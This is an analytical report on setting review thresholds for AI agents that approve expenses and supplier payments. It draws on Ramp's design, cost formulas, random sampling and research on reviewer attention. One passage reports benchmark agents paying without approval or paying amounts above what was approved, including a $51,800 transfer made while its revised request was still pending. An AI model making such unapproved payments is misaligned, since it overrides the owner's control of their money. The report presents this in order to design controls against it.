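*How To Build Agents Users Can Trust*, which Ramp's engineers published in 2025, describes fixed rules on top of the AI's judgment, including dollar limits, lists of blocked vendors and restrictions on categories. A fixed rule gives the same result every time, regardless of the AI model's output. The agent also takes flags into account, such as a warning about a duplicate receipt, but they do not override its reading of the policy. An owner who wants every suspected duplicate to reach a person should check that the approval workflow does this.

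Customers can choose how much freedom to give the agent. In the engineers' examples, a cautious customer has a person review every expense above $50, while a less cautious one has a person review only the expenses the agent flags as suspect. Ramp often uses the second setting itself.

At first, Ramp's agent only made suggestions, so customers could see its mistakes before relying on it. They could then let it act on some expenses, and later on all of them. Coding agents such as Claude Code have a similar progression toward automatic approval. But Ramp can now turn on automatic approval from the start for new businesses that keep its default workflows, so a new customer might skip the suggestion stage without realizing it.

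For a trial, Ramp advises sending test expenses to a human reviewer and showing the agent's recommendations only to administrators and owners. Other reviewers then cannot copy the agent's answer. A sole owner would see the recommendations, which would make an independent comparison harder.

Ramp says that its agents send people only the 10 to 15 percent of expenses that need further judgment. At that rate, the example firm's owner would review 100 to 150 payments a month instead of 1,000. Even if those included all five wrong payments, at least 95 percent of them would be false alarms, and the time spent reviewing them matters when setting the threshold.

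The queue could be longer. Ramp's engineers reported that the agent fully handled more than 65 percent of approvals within Ramp, which suggests that people were involved in up to 35 percent. At that rate, the example firm would have as many as 350 payments a month to review. Ramp does not explain the difference, which may come from different dates or counting methods.

### Ramp's case against reading everything

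Ramp argues that reviewing every expense wastes time. In its example, a $5 latte takes 14 minutes of work and costs more than $20 in overhead. The employee spends four minutes on the receipt, the manager three on a follow-up question, and a finance associate seven on checking and recording the expense. Automatic approval could save the manager's time and some of the associate's, but the employee still has to submit the receipt.

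Ramp also argues that people review badly. In an example that is illustrative rather than drawn from data, one reviewer approves a seat upgrade, another rejects the same upgrade, and a third approves it "just to clear the queue."

One customer, the software company Highspot, told Ramp that it used to have hundreds of unapproved expenses and that managers now review a handful of transactions. This testimony is useful evidence about workload, but it does not show whether managers read the remaining transactions any more carefully.

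### Why Ramp rejected confidence scores

Ramp's engineers rejected the simpler design of asking the AI model how confident it is in each decision and sending a person everything below a threshold such as 80 percent. They wrote that a language model will readily produce a confidence score of 70 to 80 percent, but the score will be almost the same every time. They compared this to asking a person for a number off the top of their head. The answer may sound reasonable, but it is not reproducible.

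Scores like these are a poor basis for deciding which expenses to send to a person. If nearly every expense scores between 70 and 80, a threshold of 65 flags almost none of them and a threshold of 85 flags almost all. A threshold of 75 would split them, but the flagged expenses might not be much more likely to be wrong than the rest.

The engineers did describe confidence scores as a strength of traditional statistical models. Stripe, for example, uses machine learning to give each card purchase a fraud risk score, which a business can use to decide whether to approve the purchase.

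Ramp instead makes the model choose among the three categories and lets it answer that it is unsure, with a reason, so the reviewer knows where to look. The engineers say these categories are more accurate than scores and easier to explain, but they give no figures. The model can also choose the wrong category, and if it wrongly approves an expense that meets the conditions for automatic approval, no person sees that expense before approval.

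The engineers were writing about 2025 models, and newer ones may be better at judging their own reliability. An owner considering a product that uses such scores could ask the vendor how often high-scoring payments turned out to be wrong.

### Lenient reviewers

Ramp also needed a set of correct answers to test the agent against. The engineers found that customers' finance teams, whose decisions were the obvious source, often approved reasonable expenses that did not fully comply with the policy. If Ramp had always treated those approvals as correct, the agent could have become too lenient.

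Ramp's staff built what they call golden datasets by carefully reviewing each expense and working out the correct decision, using only the information in Ramp's system.

An owner might test an agent by comparing its decisions with past approvals. If the two almost always match, the agent may be accurate, or it may be repeating the reviewer's mistakes. Carefully checking a few dozen old bills would be a better test than counting matches across thousands.

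The engineers' observation also suggests that people who review expenses one by one often approve ones that their company's written rules forbid, though the engineers did not publish a count. Some of those approvals are probably sensible, since a manager may know why a client dinner ran over the limit. An owner can also waive the firm's rules, and a payment made under such a waiver is not wrong in the sense used here.

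Golden datasets can contain wrong labels for supplier bills. If an invoice, an order and a false delivery record all agree, a careful reviewer using only the system's information would mark the payment as correct, even though the owner might know that the goods never came.

### What 99 percent accuracy leaves out

Ramp says its agents enforce policy with 99 percent accuracy. It does not state what share of wrong expenses they catch, and overall accuracy is a very poor measure of that share when wrong expenses are rare. Suppose three programs each check the example firm's 1,000 payments, five of which are wrong, and either pay or reject each one.

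| Program | Wrong payments rejected | Correct payments rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 of 5 | 10 of 995 | 99% |
| Second | 0 of 5 | 5 of 995 | 99% |
| Third, which pays everything | 0 of 5 | 0 of 995 | 99.5% |

The first and second programs are both 99 percent accurate, even though the first stops every wrong payment and the second stops none. The third program scores highest, although it does no checking.

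Employees probably break expense policies more often than suppliers send wrong bills, so Ramp's figure may be more informative for expenses than the table suggests. But Ramp does not say how it counts the expenses that the agent sends to a person. If it leaves them out, the figure covers only the easier cases.

Ramp's comparisons also don't show how much out-of-policy spending its agents miss. At launch, Ramp said that its agents catch 15 times more of this spending than non-AI alternatives, and it later said that teams using the Policy Agent catch 7 times more. If the first figure means 15 times as much, the alternatives could have caught at most about 7 percent, since the agents can't catch more than all of it. If the alternatives caught only 1 percent, the agents would catch 15 percent and miss 85 percent.

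PYMNTS reported further Ramp data from 50,000 businesses. At companies that used agents for expense management, out-of-policy spending events fell by 62 percent over two years, and the rate of flags fell by 60 percent. Employees may have learned the rules, or companies may have rewritten them. The agents may also have missed more violations. A company could check for missed violations by having someone examine a random sample of the expenses the agent approved, much as GAO expected agencies to keep sampling payments under full automation.

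Ramp's published figures don't include *f*, the share of wrong payments that the software flags, or *c*, the share of flagged wrong payments that the reviewer stops.

### Expenses and supplier payments

Even good figures for expenses would apply only partly to bills, because a wrongly approved expense is often easier to correct than a wrongly paid bill. Companies often review company card purchases after the employee has made them. A reviewer who disagrees with the agent's approval can override it and ask the employee, who usually still works there, to repay the money. Reimbursements are more like supplier bills, since the company can review the claim before it pays.

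Card purchases by an AI agent also leave some time to correct mistakes. Stripe allows disputes up to 110 days after a transaction clears, although a dispute does not guarantee a refund. Aion also sends money by wire, which is much harder to reverse, and by ACH and the instant-payment networks RTP and FedNow.

Ramp's engineers considered the cost of errors when choosing their problem, and they recommend language models for work in which automation is worth far more than occasional errors cost. They describe finance as full of tasks with a low chance of catastrophic failure. Unlike a $40 lunch, a $40,000 wire to a supplier whose bank details changed last week does not fit that description. An owner who adapts Ramp's design to supplier bills should probably add a fixed rule that sends every such payment to a person, whatever the agent recommends.

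## Setting the escalation threshold: costs, error rates and the reviewer's capacity

Many products ask the owner to set an amount above which the system holds a payment, and an owner with no better information will probably pick a round number that feels safe. A short calculation can give a better threshold by comparing the money a review is likely to save with the time it takes and the delay it causes. The calculation requires estimates of how often payments are wrong and how often a reviewer notices. Vendors such as Ramp do not publish these rates, so most owners will have to start with guesses and correct them later.

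### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a bill has a probability *p* of being wrong. If the system pays a wrong bill without asking, the business loses *L*, the part of the payment it cannot recover.

If the system holds the bill instead, the owner spends time on it, at a cost of *c*. If the bill is good, the delay costs *k* on average, in late fees, lost discounts or calls from the supplier. If the bill is wrong, the owner stops it with probability *q*, and otherwise the business loses *L* after all. (In the earlier formula *f* × *c*, the letter *c* stood for the catch rate. From here on, *q* is the catch rate and *c* is a cost.)

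| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Pay without review | *p*·*L* |
| Hold for review | *c* + (1 − *p*)·*k* + *p*·(1 − *q*)·*L* |

Holding the bill is worthwhile when it has the lower expected cost. Subtracting *p*·(1 − *q*)·*L* from both lines gives a simple rule. The system should flag a payment when

*p*·*q*·*L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*k*

The left side is the loss that a review prevents on average, and the right side is what the review costs.

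Suppose that 1 in 1,000 ordinary payments is wrong and the owner catches 80 percent of the wrong ones. A review takes five minutes of time worth $48 an hour, so *c* is $4, and delaying a good payment costs $1 on average. The right side is then almost exactly $5, and the left side is 0.0008 × *L*. Review is worthwhile when the unrecoverable loss is above about $6,250. Reviewing an $800 bill would cost $5 and save an expected 64 cents.

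If the owner catches only 20 percent of wrong payments, review is worth its cost only for payments above about $25,000. A less attentive owner should review fewer payments because each review prevents less loss but takes just as long. The owner may gain more from improving the reviews than from moving the threshold.

*L* is often much smaller than the bill. If a supplier overcharges by 5 percent on a $10,000 invoice, the business loses about $500. *L* also depends on the payment method. If the owner expects to recover three quarters of a bad card payment through a chargeback, a $25,000 card payment puts as much money at risk as an irreversible $6,250 wire.

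The rule extends one that Höppner, Baesens and colleagues derived for banks in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020). A bank should treat a transfer as fraudulent when the probability of fraud exceeds the fixed cost of investigating it divided by the transfer amount. In their example, a €1,000 transfer has a 10 percent chance of being fraudulent. Letting it through costs €100 on average and investigating costs €10, so the bank should investigate even though the transfer is probably legitimate.

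Their formula follows from the owner's rule if *q* is 1, *k* is zero and *L* is the whole amount. They therefore assume that investigating a fraud always stops it. That may be nearly true when a bank blocks a transfer and calls the customer, but it is much less likely when an owner glances at a phone between customers.

A reviewer can also refuse a good payment. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior AI agent can pass its task to a senior one, which could make a similar mistake by replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. If the senior is right 80 percent of the time, the junior should therefore keep any nearly finished task that it has more than an 80 percent chance of getting right.

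An owner who reviews a good bill usually approves it, so the problem is smaller. But if the owner wrongly refuses one good bill in 50, and each mistake takes $50 of work to sort out, that adds $1 to *k* and raises the threshold from $6,250 to about $7,500.

Unanswered flags lower the effective *q* if the default is to pay and raise *k* if the default is to hold. A catch rate measured when the owner wasn't busy is therefore unreliable for an owner who often misses the deadline.

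### Estimating how often payments are wrong

The hardest number to estimate is *p*. It covers suppliers' mistakes and fraud as well as the AI agent's own errors, and a small firm may discover only a few wrong payments a year.

In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) tested 12 AI models on 80 tasks each, in which an agent bought data from simulated sellers, some of whom tried to overcharge it or bill it twice. About 12 percent of the 960 runs contained a payment or budget error, but Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 made none.

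The choice of model clearly matters. But a restaurant's suppliers are probably more honest than the benchmark's sellers, so the 12 percent is a poor estimate of *p* for ordinary bills. And 80 tasks are far too few for even a clean record to establish an error rate of 1 in 1,000. BlockRun, the company that developed the benchmark, also operates the gateway the models ran through, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

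An owner could let the agent estimate *p* for each bill and ask for help when it is unsure. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested how well eight language models make this kind of decision. In their version of the rule, a model should ask a person when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error). If an error costs four times as much as asking, the threshold is 75 percent.

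The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and then either acted on the prediction or passed the decision to a person. The researchers told the models how accurate the prediction was likely to be. They estimated that GPT-5-mini tended to act once that accuracy was above about 53 percent, while two other models would have tended to pass the decision to a person even at 100 percent.

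The researchers also inferred how accurate the models estimated they would be without that help. The models were overconfident in 66 percent of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80 percent and an actual accuracy of 78 percent. But the average hid errors in both directions. The model's estimate was 38 percentage points too low on some loan decisions and 27 points too high on some decisions about toxic comments.

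When the researchers told GPT-5-mini what errors cost and let it reason for longer, it chose correctly when to ask 87 percent of the time, up from 65 percent. The models tested are older, and current ones may do better.

Payments need much finer judgments, though. For a $10,000 wire and a $4 review, the threshold in this version of the rule is 99.96 percent. An owner would need records of many thousands of payments to learn whether an agent is right more often when it reports 99.96 percent confidence than when it reports 99.9 percent. Similarly, Höppner and colleagues warn that their rule requires fraud probabilities that match how often fraud actually happens, so a score that only ranks transfers from most to least suspicious is not enough.

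A small firm is probably safer estimating *p* for broad groups of payments, such as those to regular suppliers and those to new ones, and having ordinary software apply the thresholds.

### The example firm's queue

The example firm makes 1,000 payments a month, five of them wrong. Suppose it installs a detector that flags 80 percent of wrong payments and 5 percent of good ones. These rates are invented, but they are similar to a target in *AESP* (Wang, 2026), which proposes a system for controlling what AI agents spend. The target is to block at least 90 percent of unauthorized transactions while blocking or escalating at most 5 percent of legitimate ones. Wang presents this as a hypothesis to test.

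The firm's detector flags four of the five wrong payments and about 50 of the 995 good ones, so the owner has about 54 payments to review each month. The fifth wrong payment goes out without review. Roughly one in 13 flagged payments is wrong, compared with one in 200 of all payments.

The detector flags only 80 percent of wrong payments, so exception review stops more of them than per-item approval only if the owner's catch rate in the queue is more than 1.25 times (1 ÷ 0.8) the rate when reading every bill. An owner who catches 40 percent when reading all 1,000 bills would need to catch more than 50 percent in the short queue. That seems achievable, especially as laboratory experiments suggest that people find a larger share of targets when targets are more common. But an owner who already catches more than 80 percent cannot do better by switching, even by catching every wrong payment in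 the queue.

The detector also changes the result of the cost rule. Among flagged payments, *p* is about 7 percent, so with an 80 percent catch rate a review is worth its cost when the unrecoverable loss is above about $83. Among the 946 unflagged payments, one is wrong, so *p* is about 0.1 percent and a review is worth its cost only when the loss is above about $6,250. The owner should therefore review nearly everything the detector flags and the few very large payments it does not.

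Most detectors have adjustable sensitivity. The next table compares some settings for the same firm, again with invented rates, a review cost of $4 and a delay cost of $1.

| Setting | Good payments flagged | Wrong payments flagged, on average | Flags a month | Prevalence in the queue | Monthly cost of review and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1% | 3 of 5 | 13 | 23% | $62 |
| Middle | 5% | 4 of 5 | 54 | 7% | $265 |
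| Broad | 15% | 4.75 of 5 | 154 | 3% | $765 |
| Per-item approval | 100% | 5 of 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% | $4,995 |

Moving from the narrow setting to the middle one costs another $203 a month and sends the owner one more wrong payment to review. If the owner catches 80 percent of the wrong payments sent for review at every setting, the firm pays about $254 for each additional one it stops. That figure rises to about $830 when moving from middle to broad, and to about $21,000 when moving from broad to reading everything.

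If a typical wrong payment costs the firm $500 that it cannot recover, the middle setting is the best of these. Reviewing every bill would make sense only if the few wrong payments that the broad setting misses were very large.

This comparison favors the longer queues because it assumes that the owner reads the thousandth bill as carefully as the first. At the middle setting, an owner who catches 80 percent stops 3.2 wrong payments a month. At the broad setting, the owner would stop fewer than that if the longer queue pushed the catch rate below about 67 percent, despite doing almost three times as much work.

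### Why amount alone is a weak trigger

The amount of a payment affects how much the business could lose, but it is a much weaker guide to whether the payment is wrong. Suppose a criminal emails the firm new bank details for a regular supplier, and the next invoice is for the usual $3,000. An escalation threshold of $6,250 would let the payment through. A useful trigger has to respond to the suspicious change of bank details.

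In the cost rule, the amount changes *L*, while a new payee or bank account changes *p*. The following table shows how much difference this can make. The error rates are again assumptions, and the costs are still $4 and $1.

| Payment | Assumed chance it is wrong | Review pays above, if the owner catches 80% | Review pays above, if the owner catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill from a known supplier | 0.1% | $6,250 | $25,000 |
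| First payment to a new supplier | 1% | $620 | $2,500 |
| Payment after a change of bank details | 5% | $120 | $500 |

A single dollar threshold cannot suit all of these payments. If the owner sets it at $6,250, risky payments of $2,000 go out without review, but a threshold of $120 fills the queue with electricity bills.

The type of flag should also determine the type of review. Suppose a $5,000 payment to a changed account has a 5 percent chance of being fraudulent. A five-minute look at the invoice may catch only 20 percent of such frauds, because the forged details look normal. After subtracting the cost of review and delay, that check saves about $45 on average. If calling the supplier on a number already on file takes 15 minutes and catches 90 percent, the call saves about $212 on average after the same kinds of costs.

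Amount thresholds can also fail when a supplier splits a large charge into several invoices, which may have an innocent reason, such as a builder billing in stages. Three invoices for $3,000 each would pass a $6,250 threshold, although they total $9,000. A cumulative cap adds up what the firm has paid a supplier over a week or a month and flags the payment that would take the total above the limit. With a monthly cap of $6,250, the system would pay the first two invoices and hold the third. The owner might still lose $6,000, but would have a chance to stop the remaining $3,000.

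When a payment would exceed a cumulative cap, the system can either send it to a person or decline it. *APEX* (2026), which describes spending controls for AI agents that buy access to online services, reports experiments in which such payments were declined. Spending limits reduced total spending by 27.3 percent, or $150, but only 52.8 percent of requests succeeded, because the software blocked those that exceeded the budget. The $150 is a real saving only if the business did not need what the agent was trying to buy. A business usually owes the money on a supplier bill, so it makes more sense to send the payment to the owner than to decline it.

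Under a first-payment rule, a person reviews the first payment to any new payee, whatever the amount. The rule is one of eight checks in Wang's design, along with a limit per transaction, a list of approved recipients and overall budget limits. A request that fails any check goes to the owner's device for approval. GAO similarly suggested that agencies keep first-time suppliers out of fast pay. The rule adds little review work for a firm that rarely changes suppliers, but it does not protect against a familiar supplier who starts to overcharge.

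Simple comparisons can catch other errors that amount thresholds miss. In tests by Chen and colleagues, duplicate payments and prices above the seller's list price were the main cause of 110 of the 175 failed runs. Each purchase typically cost a few cents or less. In one task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid a seller another $0.001 for a document it already had. Checking the agent's own receipts would have caught this error, which was too small for any sensible dollar threshold to flag. Chen and colleagues recommend checking receipts and prices before payment, and a business can run the same checks on ordinary invoices.

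A business can combine several triggers for review. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol for proving who authorized a transaction. Its example uses a list of approved vendors, limits of $5,000 and $25,000, and verification of the payee and the destination account. Payments above $25,000 also require a second approver. A sole owner could replace the second approver with a phone call or a day's wait before the largest payments.

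None of these triggers helps if the agent can pay without waiting for a reviewer's answer. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking work, includes tasks in which an agent must get approval for a particular payment before making it. A Gemini model acted without approval or used an amount other than the approved one in 17 of the 64 attempts where it went ahead with such a payment, compared with 13 of 63 for Sol, 11 of 61 for Opus and none of 67 for Grok. One agent transferred $51,800 when it had authority for only $43,650, even though it could see that its revised request was still pending.

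In the cost rule, an agent that ignores some of the owner's decisions has the same effect as a lower catch rate. Separate software can prevent this by comparing each payment with the approval and blocking any payment that differs. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents, describes such a control for a bank. Each approval covers a specific payee, account, amount, currency and date, and any change requires a new approval. The agent has no credentials that would let it bypass the check.

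### Random checks of payments that nobody flagged

An empty queue could mean that every bill was right or that the detector has stopped working. Supplier complaints and bank reconciliation reveal only some errors. A supplier who wasn't paid will complain, but one who was paid twice may say nothing. Reconciliation can reveal a payment that looks strange, but an overcharge by a regular supplier looks normal. So the owner has to check some unflagged payments at random, as federal agencies do with their smaller vouchers.

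Finding no errors in a random sample is more reassuring when the sample is larger. If a share *e* of unflagged payments is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find no errors is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound, the largest error rate still reasonably consistent with a clean sample, is the value of *e* that makes this chance 5 percent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small values of *e* the logarithm of (1 − *e*) is about −*e*. So *n* × *e* is about 3, and the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

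Sixty clean checks therefore rule out error rates above about 5 percent. It takes 300 to rule out rates above 1 percent, and 3,000 to rule out rates above 0.1 percent. For the three models that made no payment errors in 80 benchmark tasks, the bound is about 3.75 percent, even if the tasks were a fair sample of the work the owner plans to give them. If one of the *n* checks finds an error, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

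At the example firm, one of the 946 unflagged payments each month is wrong. If the owner checks 30 of them at random each month, the chance of finding the wrong one is about 3 percent. Over a year, the owner would do 360 checks and have about a one in three chance of finding any of the 12 wrong payments. If those checks found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate among unflagged payments would be about 0.8 percent, or about eight wrong payments a month.

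A small firm can use random checks to find out whether its detector has failed badly, but not to confirm that it works very well. Within two or three months, the checks would probably expose a detector that lets through 5 percent of bills with serious errors. To measure a rate near 0.1 percent, the owner would have to check thousands of payments or pool results with other customers of the same software. A vendor could do this much more easily than any one business.

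The 3/*n* formula assumes the person checking recognizes every error. If the owner notices only 80 percent of them, the bound after a clean year rises from 0.8 percent to about 1 percent. The owner should therefore spend longer on each sampled bill than on an ordinary flagged one, for example by comparing the original invoice with the order and asking whoever received the goods. Choosing the sample with a random number generator also helps, because an owner who picks bills by eye will tend to pick those that already look odd.

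### Reviewers with limited time and attention

The cost rule treats each payment separately, but all the flags go to the same person. At five minutes each, the example firm's 54 flags take about four and a half hours a month. The broad setting would take almost 13 hours, and reading every bill would take 83.

An owner without time to review every flag could raise the thresholds until the queue is short enough, which is what GAO objected to at the Defense Department. The cost rule accounts for both the risk and the owner's time. If an extra hour of reviewing means turning away customers, *c* is higher than $4, and the thresholds should rise. The owner can then see what losses the firm is accepting and decide whether to pay a bookkeeper for a few hours.

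Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, studied how to divide one person's time among several agents. In their model, the person is available only some of the time and can answer one question per period, so each question may delay the others. They proved that no method that scores each task separately can always put the questions in the best order. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases, it reduced costs by an average of 18 to 31 percent compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

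The model assumes that the person always answers correctly, so it accounts for their limited time but not for lapses of attention. Its agents can search existing records before or after they ask a question, and can withdraw the question if they find the answer. A payment agent could shorten the owner's queue in the same way. If it flags a bill because a delivery record is missing, and a worker enters the record an hour later, the agent can withdraw the flag before the owner sees it.

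Research on learning to defer, in which software learns which cases to hand to a person, has tried to account for reviewers' mistakes. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called DeCCaF, which estimates how likely each reviewer is to judge a case correctly and then assigns a whole batch of cases so that nobody exceeds a set workload.

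The test of DeCCaF used a public dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications, modeled on real ones, of which 1.1 percent were fraudulent. An alert system flagged some applications, and DeCCaF divided the alerts among nine simulated analysts and an automatic classifier. The average cost of wrong decisions fell by 8.4 percent. DeCCaF did significantly better than an earlier learning-to-defer method in five of six scenarios, and the comparison was inconclusive in the sixth.

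That is a modest gain, and much of it presumably came from matching cases to the right analyst, which a sole owner cannot do. The alert system's results are more relevant to the example firm. About 11 percent of its alerts were for fraudulent applications when it flagged 5 percent of legitimate ones, but only about 6 percent were when it flagged 15 percent. Similarly, as the firm's detector becomes more sensitive, real problems make up a smaller share of its queue.

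DeCCaF limits how many cases a reviewer gets, but it does not account for the reviewer becoming less accurate as the day goes on. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) model this decline in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, using a method called FALCON. The accuracy of their simulated reviewers rises slightly over the first few cases, then falls along an S-shaped curve toward a minimum. FALCON counts the cases it has already given the reviewer and uses that number to help decide who should handle the next one.

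FALCON did better than four other methods on image-classification tasks, which included photographs and microscope slides of colon tissue. Its average accuracy across different divisions of labor was about 1 to 3 percentage points above the best alternative. The advantage was larger when Zhang and colleagues made the reviewers tire quickly, and smaller when the reviewers stayed accurate. They checked whether their fatigue curves were realistic using an older study of people reading mammograms, in which the share of correct recalls fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 readings. But the main tests used no human reviewers, and the model is built as if every case were equally tiring.

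If fatigue builds up within a session, the timing of the reviews matters. The example firm's 54 monthly flags come to fewer than three per business day, which should not tire the owner much. An owner who saves them all for the last evening of the month may be considerably less careful by the end, though reviewing the largest and most suspicious payments first would reduce the damage.

A fixed fatigue curve may not fit a particular person. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) instead has the software use the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong decisions. In tests with simulated reviewers, this method was more accurate than one that ignored changes over time. The method needs fairly prompt feedback on whether each decision was right, but an owner may not discover a wrongly approved bill until weeks later. Planted test items could provide quicker feedback.

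Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that because a reviewer's attention is limited, sending them more items can make a system less safe. Turan simulated this for AI coding agents, labeling 125 possible actions, from harmless edits to destructive commands, and using software to score the risk of each. Actions that scored above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer.

The reviewer catches every dangerous action they review up to a certain number of reviews, the capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25, for example, the chance is 60 percent at the 45th review. Turan then looked for the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

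| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse in every case, but Turan states that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. If reviewers tired more slowly than the curve assumes, the safest share to escalate would be higher, and if they did not tire at all, escalating everything would be safest.

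The percentages would be a bad guide for bills even if the curve were right. About two thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking, while only 0.5 percent of the example firm's payments are wrong. Escalating 64 to 72 percent of the firm's payments would mean reviewing 640 to 720 bills a month, nearly all of them good. The warning that a longer queue can reduce the catch rate still applies, as in the comparison between the middle and broad settings. Turan also points out that attackers can exploit a heavy volume of requests, which is another reason to keep false alarms down.

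Turan limits the argument to judgment calls whose consequences appear late. To check how subjective the labels were, Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and the three agreed only moderately on which actions were risky. Turan excludes cases with an objective answer that people can eventually verify, such as banking fraud. For those cases, Turan recommends measuring both the software and the person against the truth and relying on whichever predicts better.

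Most wrong bills belong in the excluded group, because the owner can usually establish later whether the firm paid an invoice twice or a delivery was incomplete, although the owner may never discover that a consultant overstated their hours. A tired owner may still miss errors, but can replace the assumed catch rate with a measured one by recording each decision on a flagged payment and checking a few months later which ones were wrong.

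## Experiments on attention to rare signals and repeated warnings

The value of a review depends heavily on the owner's catch rate, which few owners could guess. Psychologists have spent decades measuring what raises and lowers such rates, but their volunteers watched dials, searched pictures of luggage or dismissed computer warnings instead of paying bills. Their results are more useful for predicting whether a change to the queue would raise or lower the catch rate than for estimating the rate itself.

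### Attention over a long watch

Norman Mackworth studied the problem for Britain's Royal Air Force, whose radar operators had to watch a screen for hours for a faint and infrequent echo. In his clock test, published in 1948 and the subject of Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (2022), volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps and had to respond when it occasionally jumped twice as far. During a two-hour watch, the share of jumps they missed rose by roughly 10 percentage points from the first half hour to the second and changed much less after that.

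Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. It also shows up as slower reactions. When 26 men and 26 women monitored a simulated air traffic display for two hours, they took longer to notice changes in the displayed characters as the session went on. But critics have long pointed out that the evidence for a steep early fall comes almost entirely from very simple tasks. Elliott, one of the first, noted that such a fall had never appeared in close simulations of radar or sonar search, where people more commonly completed a two-hour watch without one.

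Per-item approval is somewhat like the clock test, since the owner searches many similar bills for the rare wrong one. A flag directs the owner to one particular payment, so the vigilance decrement should matter little in exception review unless the owner lets the flags pile up.

In a related problem called automation complacency, people monitor a machine less closely once it seems to work. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch.

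The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two levels every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it had missed. When monitoring was the only task, participants caught these malfunctions very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

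That last result may be the most useful for an owner, who is nearly always doing something else as well. Ten minutes reviewing the queue with no customers around might do more good than half an hour of glancing at it on a phone. The complacency result applies less directly to flagged payments, because the participants were looking for problems that the automation had failed to report. An owner does the same when approving every bill that an AI agent has already marked as fine, or when checking a random sample of unflagged payments.

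### How often people miss rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for targets in pictures somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), found much the same with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among toys, birds, clothes and fruit. Each person judged 1,400 displays in about 80 minutes. Before each set, they were told how common tools would be and warned not to start answering "absent" automatically. Half of the group could correct an answer after giving it. Those who could not missed 10 percent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 19 percent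 when a tenth did.

Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes another version of this experiment, in which members of the public looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. Some searches had 20 threats in 40 bags, and others had the same 20 threats in 1,000 bags.

| Experiment | Missed when half of the displays had a target | Missed when targets were rare |
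|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | 7% | 30% (targets in 1% of displays) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections allowed | 10% | 31% (targets in 2%) |
| Guns and knives, in Scientific American | About 20% | About 40% (targets in 2%) |

Training does not seem to remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* that expert mammogram readers missed a much higher percentage of cancers in their ordinary work, where cancers are rare, than when they read the same images in a set where half showed cancer.

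Detection can get much worse when targets are rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players screened luggage for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The research paper, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), reports that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency.

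The players seem to have responded to how often they met each kind of item. An owner reviewing flagged payments could do the same. Even if 7 percent of the example firm's flags identify real problems, most of those might be duplicates and short deliveries, while a fraudulent change of bank details might appear only once every few years. The owner could become good at catching duplicates and still approve the fraudulent change.

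These figures also give a rough estimate of whether exception review would stop more wrong payments than full review. The example firm's detector flags 80 percent of wrong payments, which make up 0.5 percent of all payments and about 7 percent of flagged ones. In the experiments with the closest target rates, Wolfe's volunteers caught 70 percent of targets at 1 percent prevalence, and Fleck and Mitroff's caught 81 percent at 10 percent prevalence. If the owner caught wrong payments at the same rates, reading everything would stop 70 percent of them, and reading only the flagged payments would stop 0.8 × 81, or about 65 percent.

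The two numbers come from different experiments and are too close to support a firm conclusion, but they suggest that reducing the low-prevalence effect may not by itself make up for what the detector misses. Saving time is a stronger argument for the short queue. The volunteers gave every display the few seconds it needed, but an owner with 1,000 bills a month probably cannot give every bill the time it needs.

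### Needing more evidence, or stopping too soon

Researchers have used two kinds of failure to explain the low-prevalence effect. Suppose the owner approves a regular supplier's invoice after a thief has changed the bank details. The owner may have read the new account number and decided it was probably fine, or may have approved the bill after looking at only the name and the amount.

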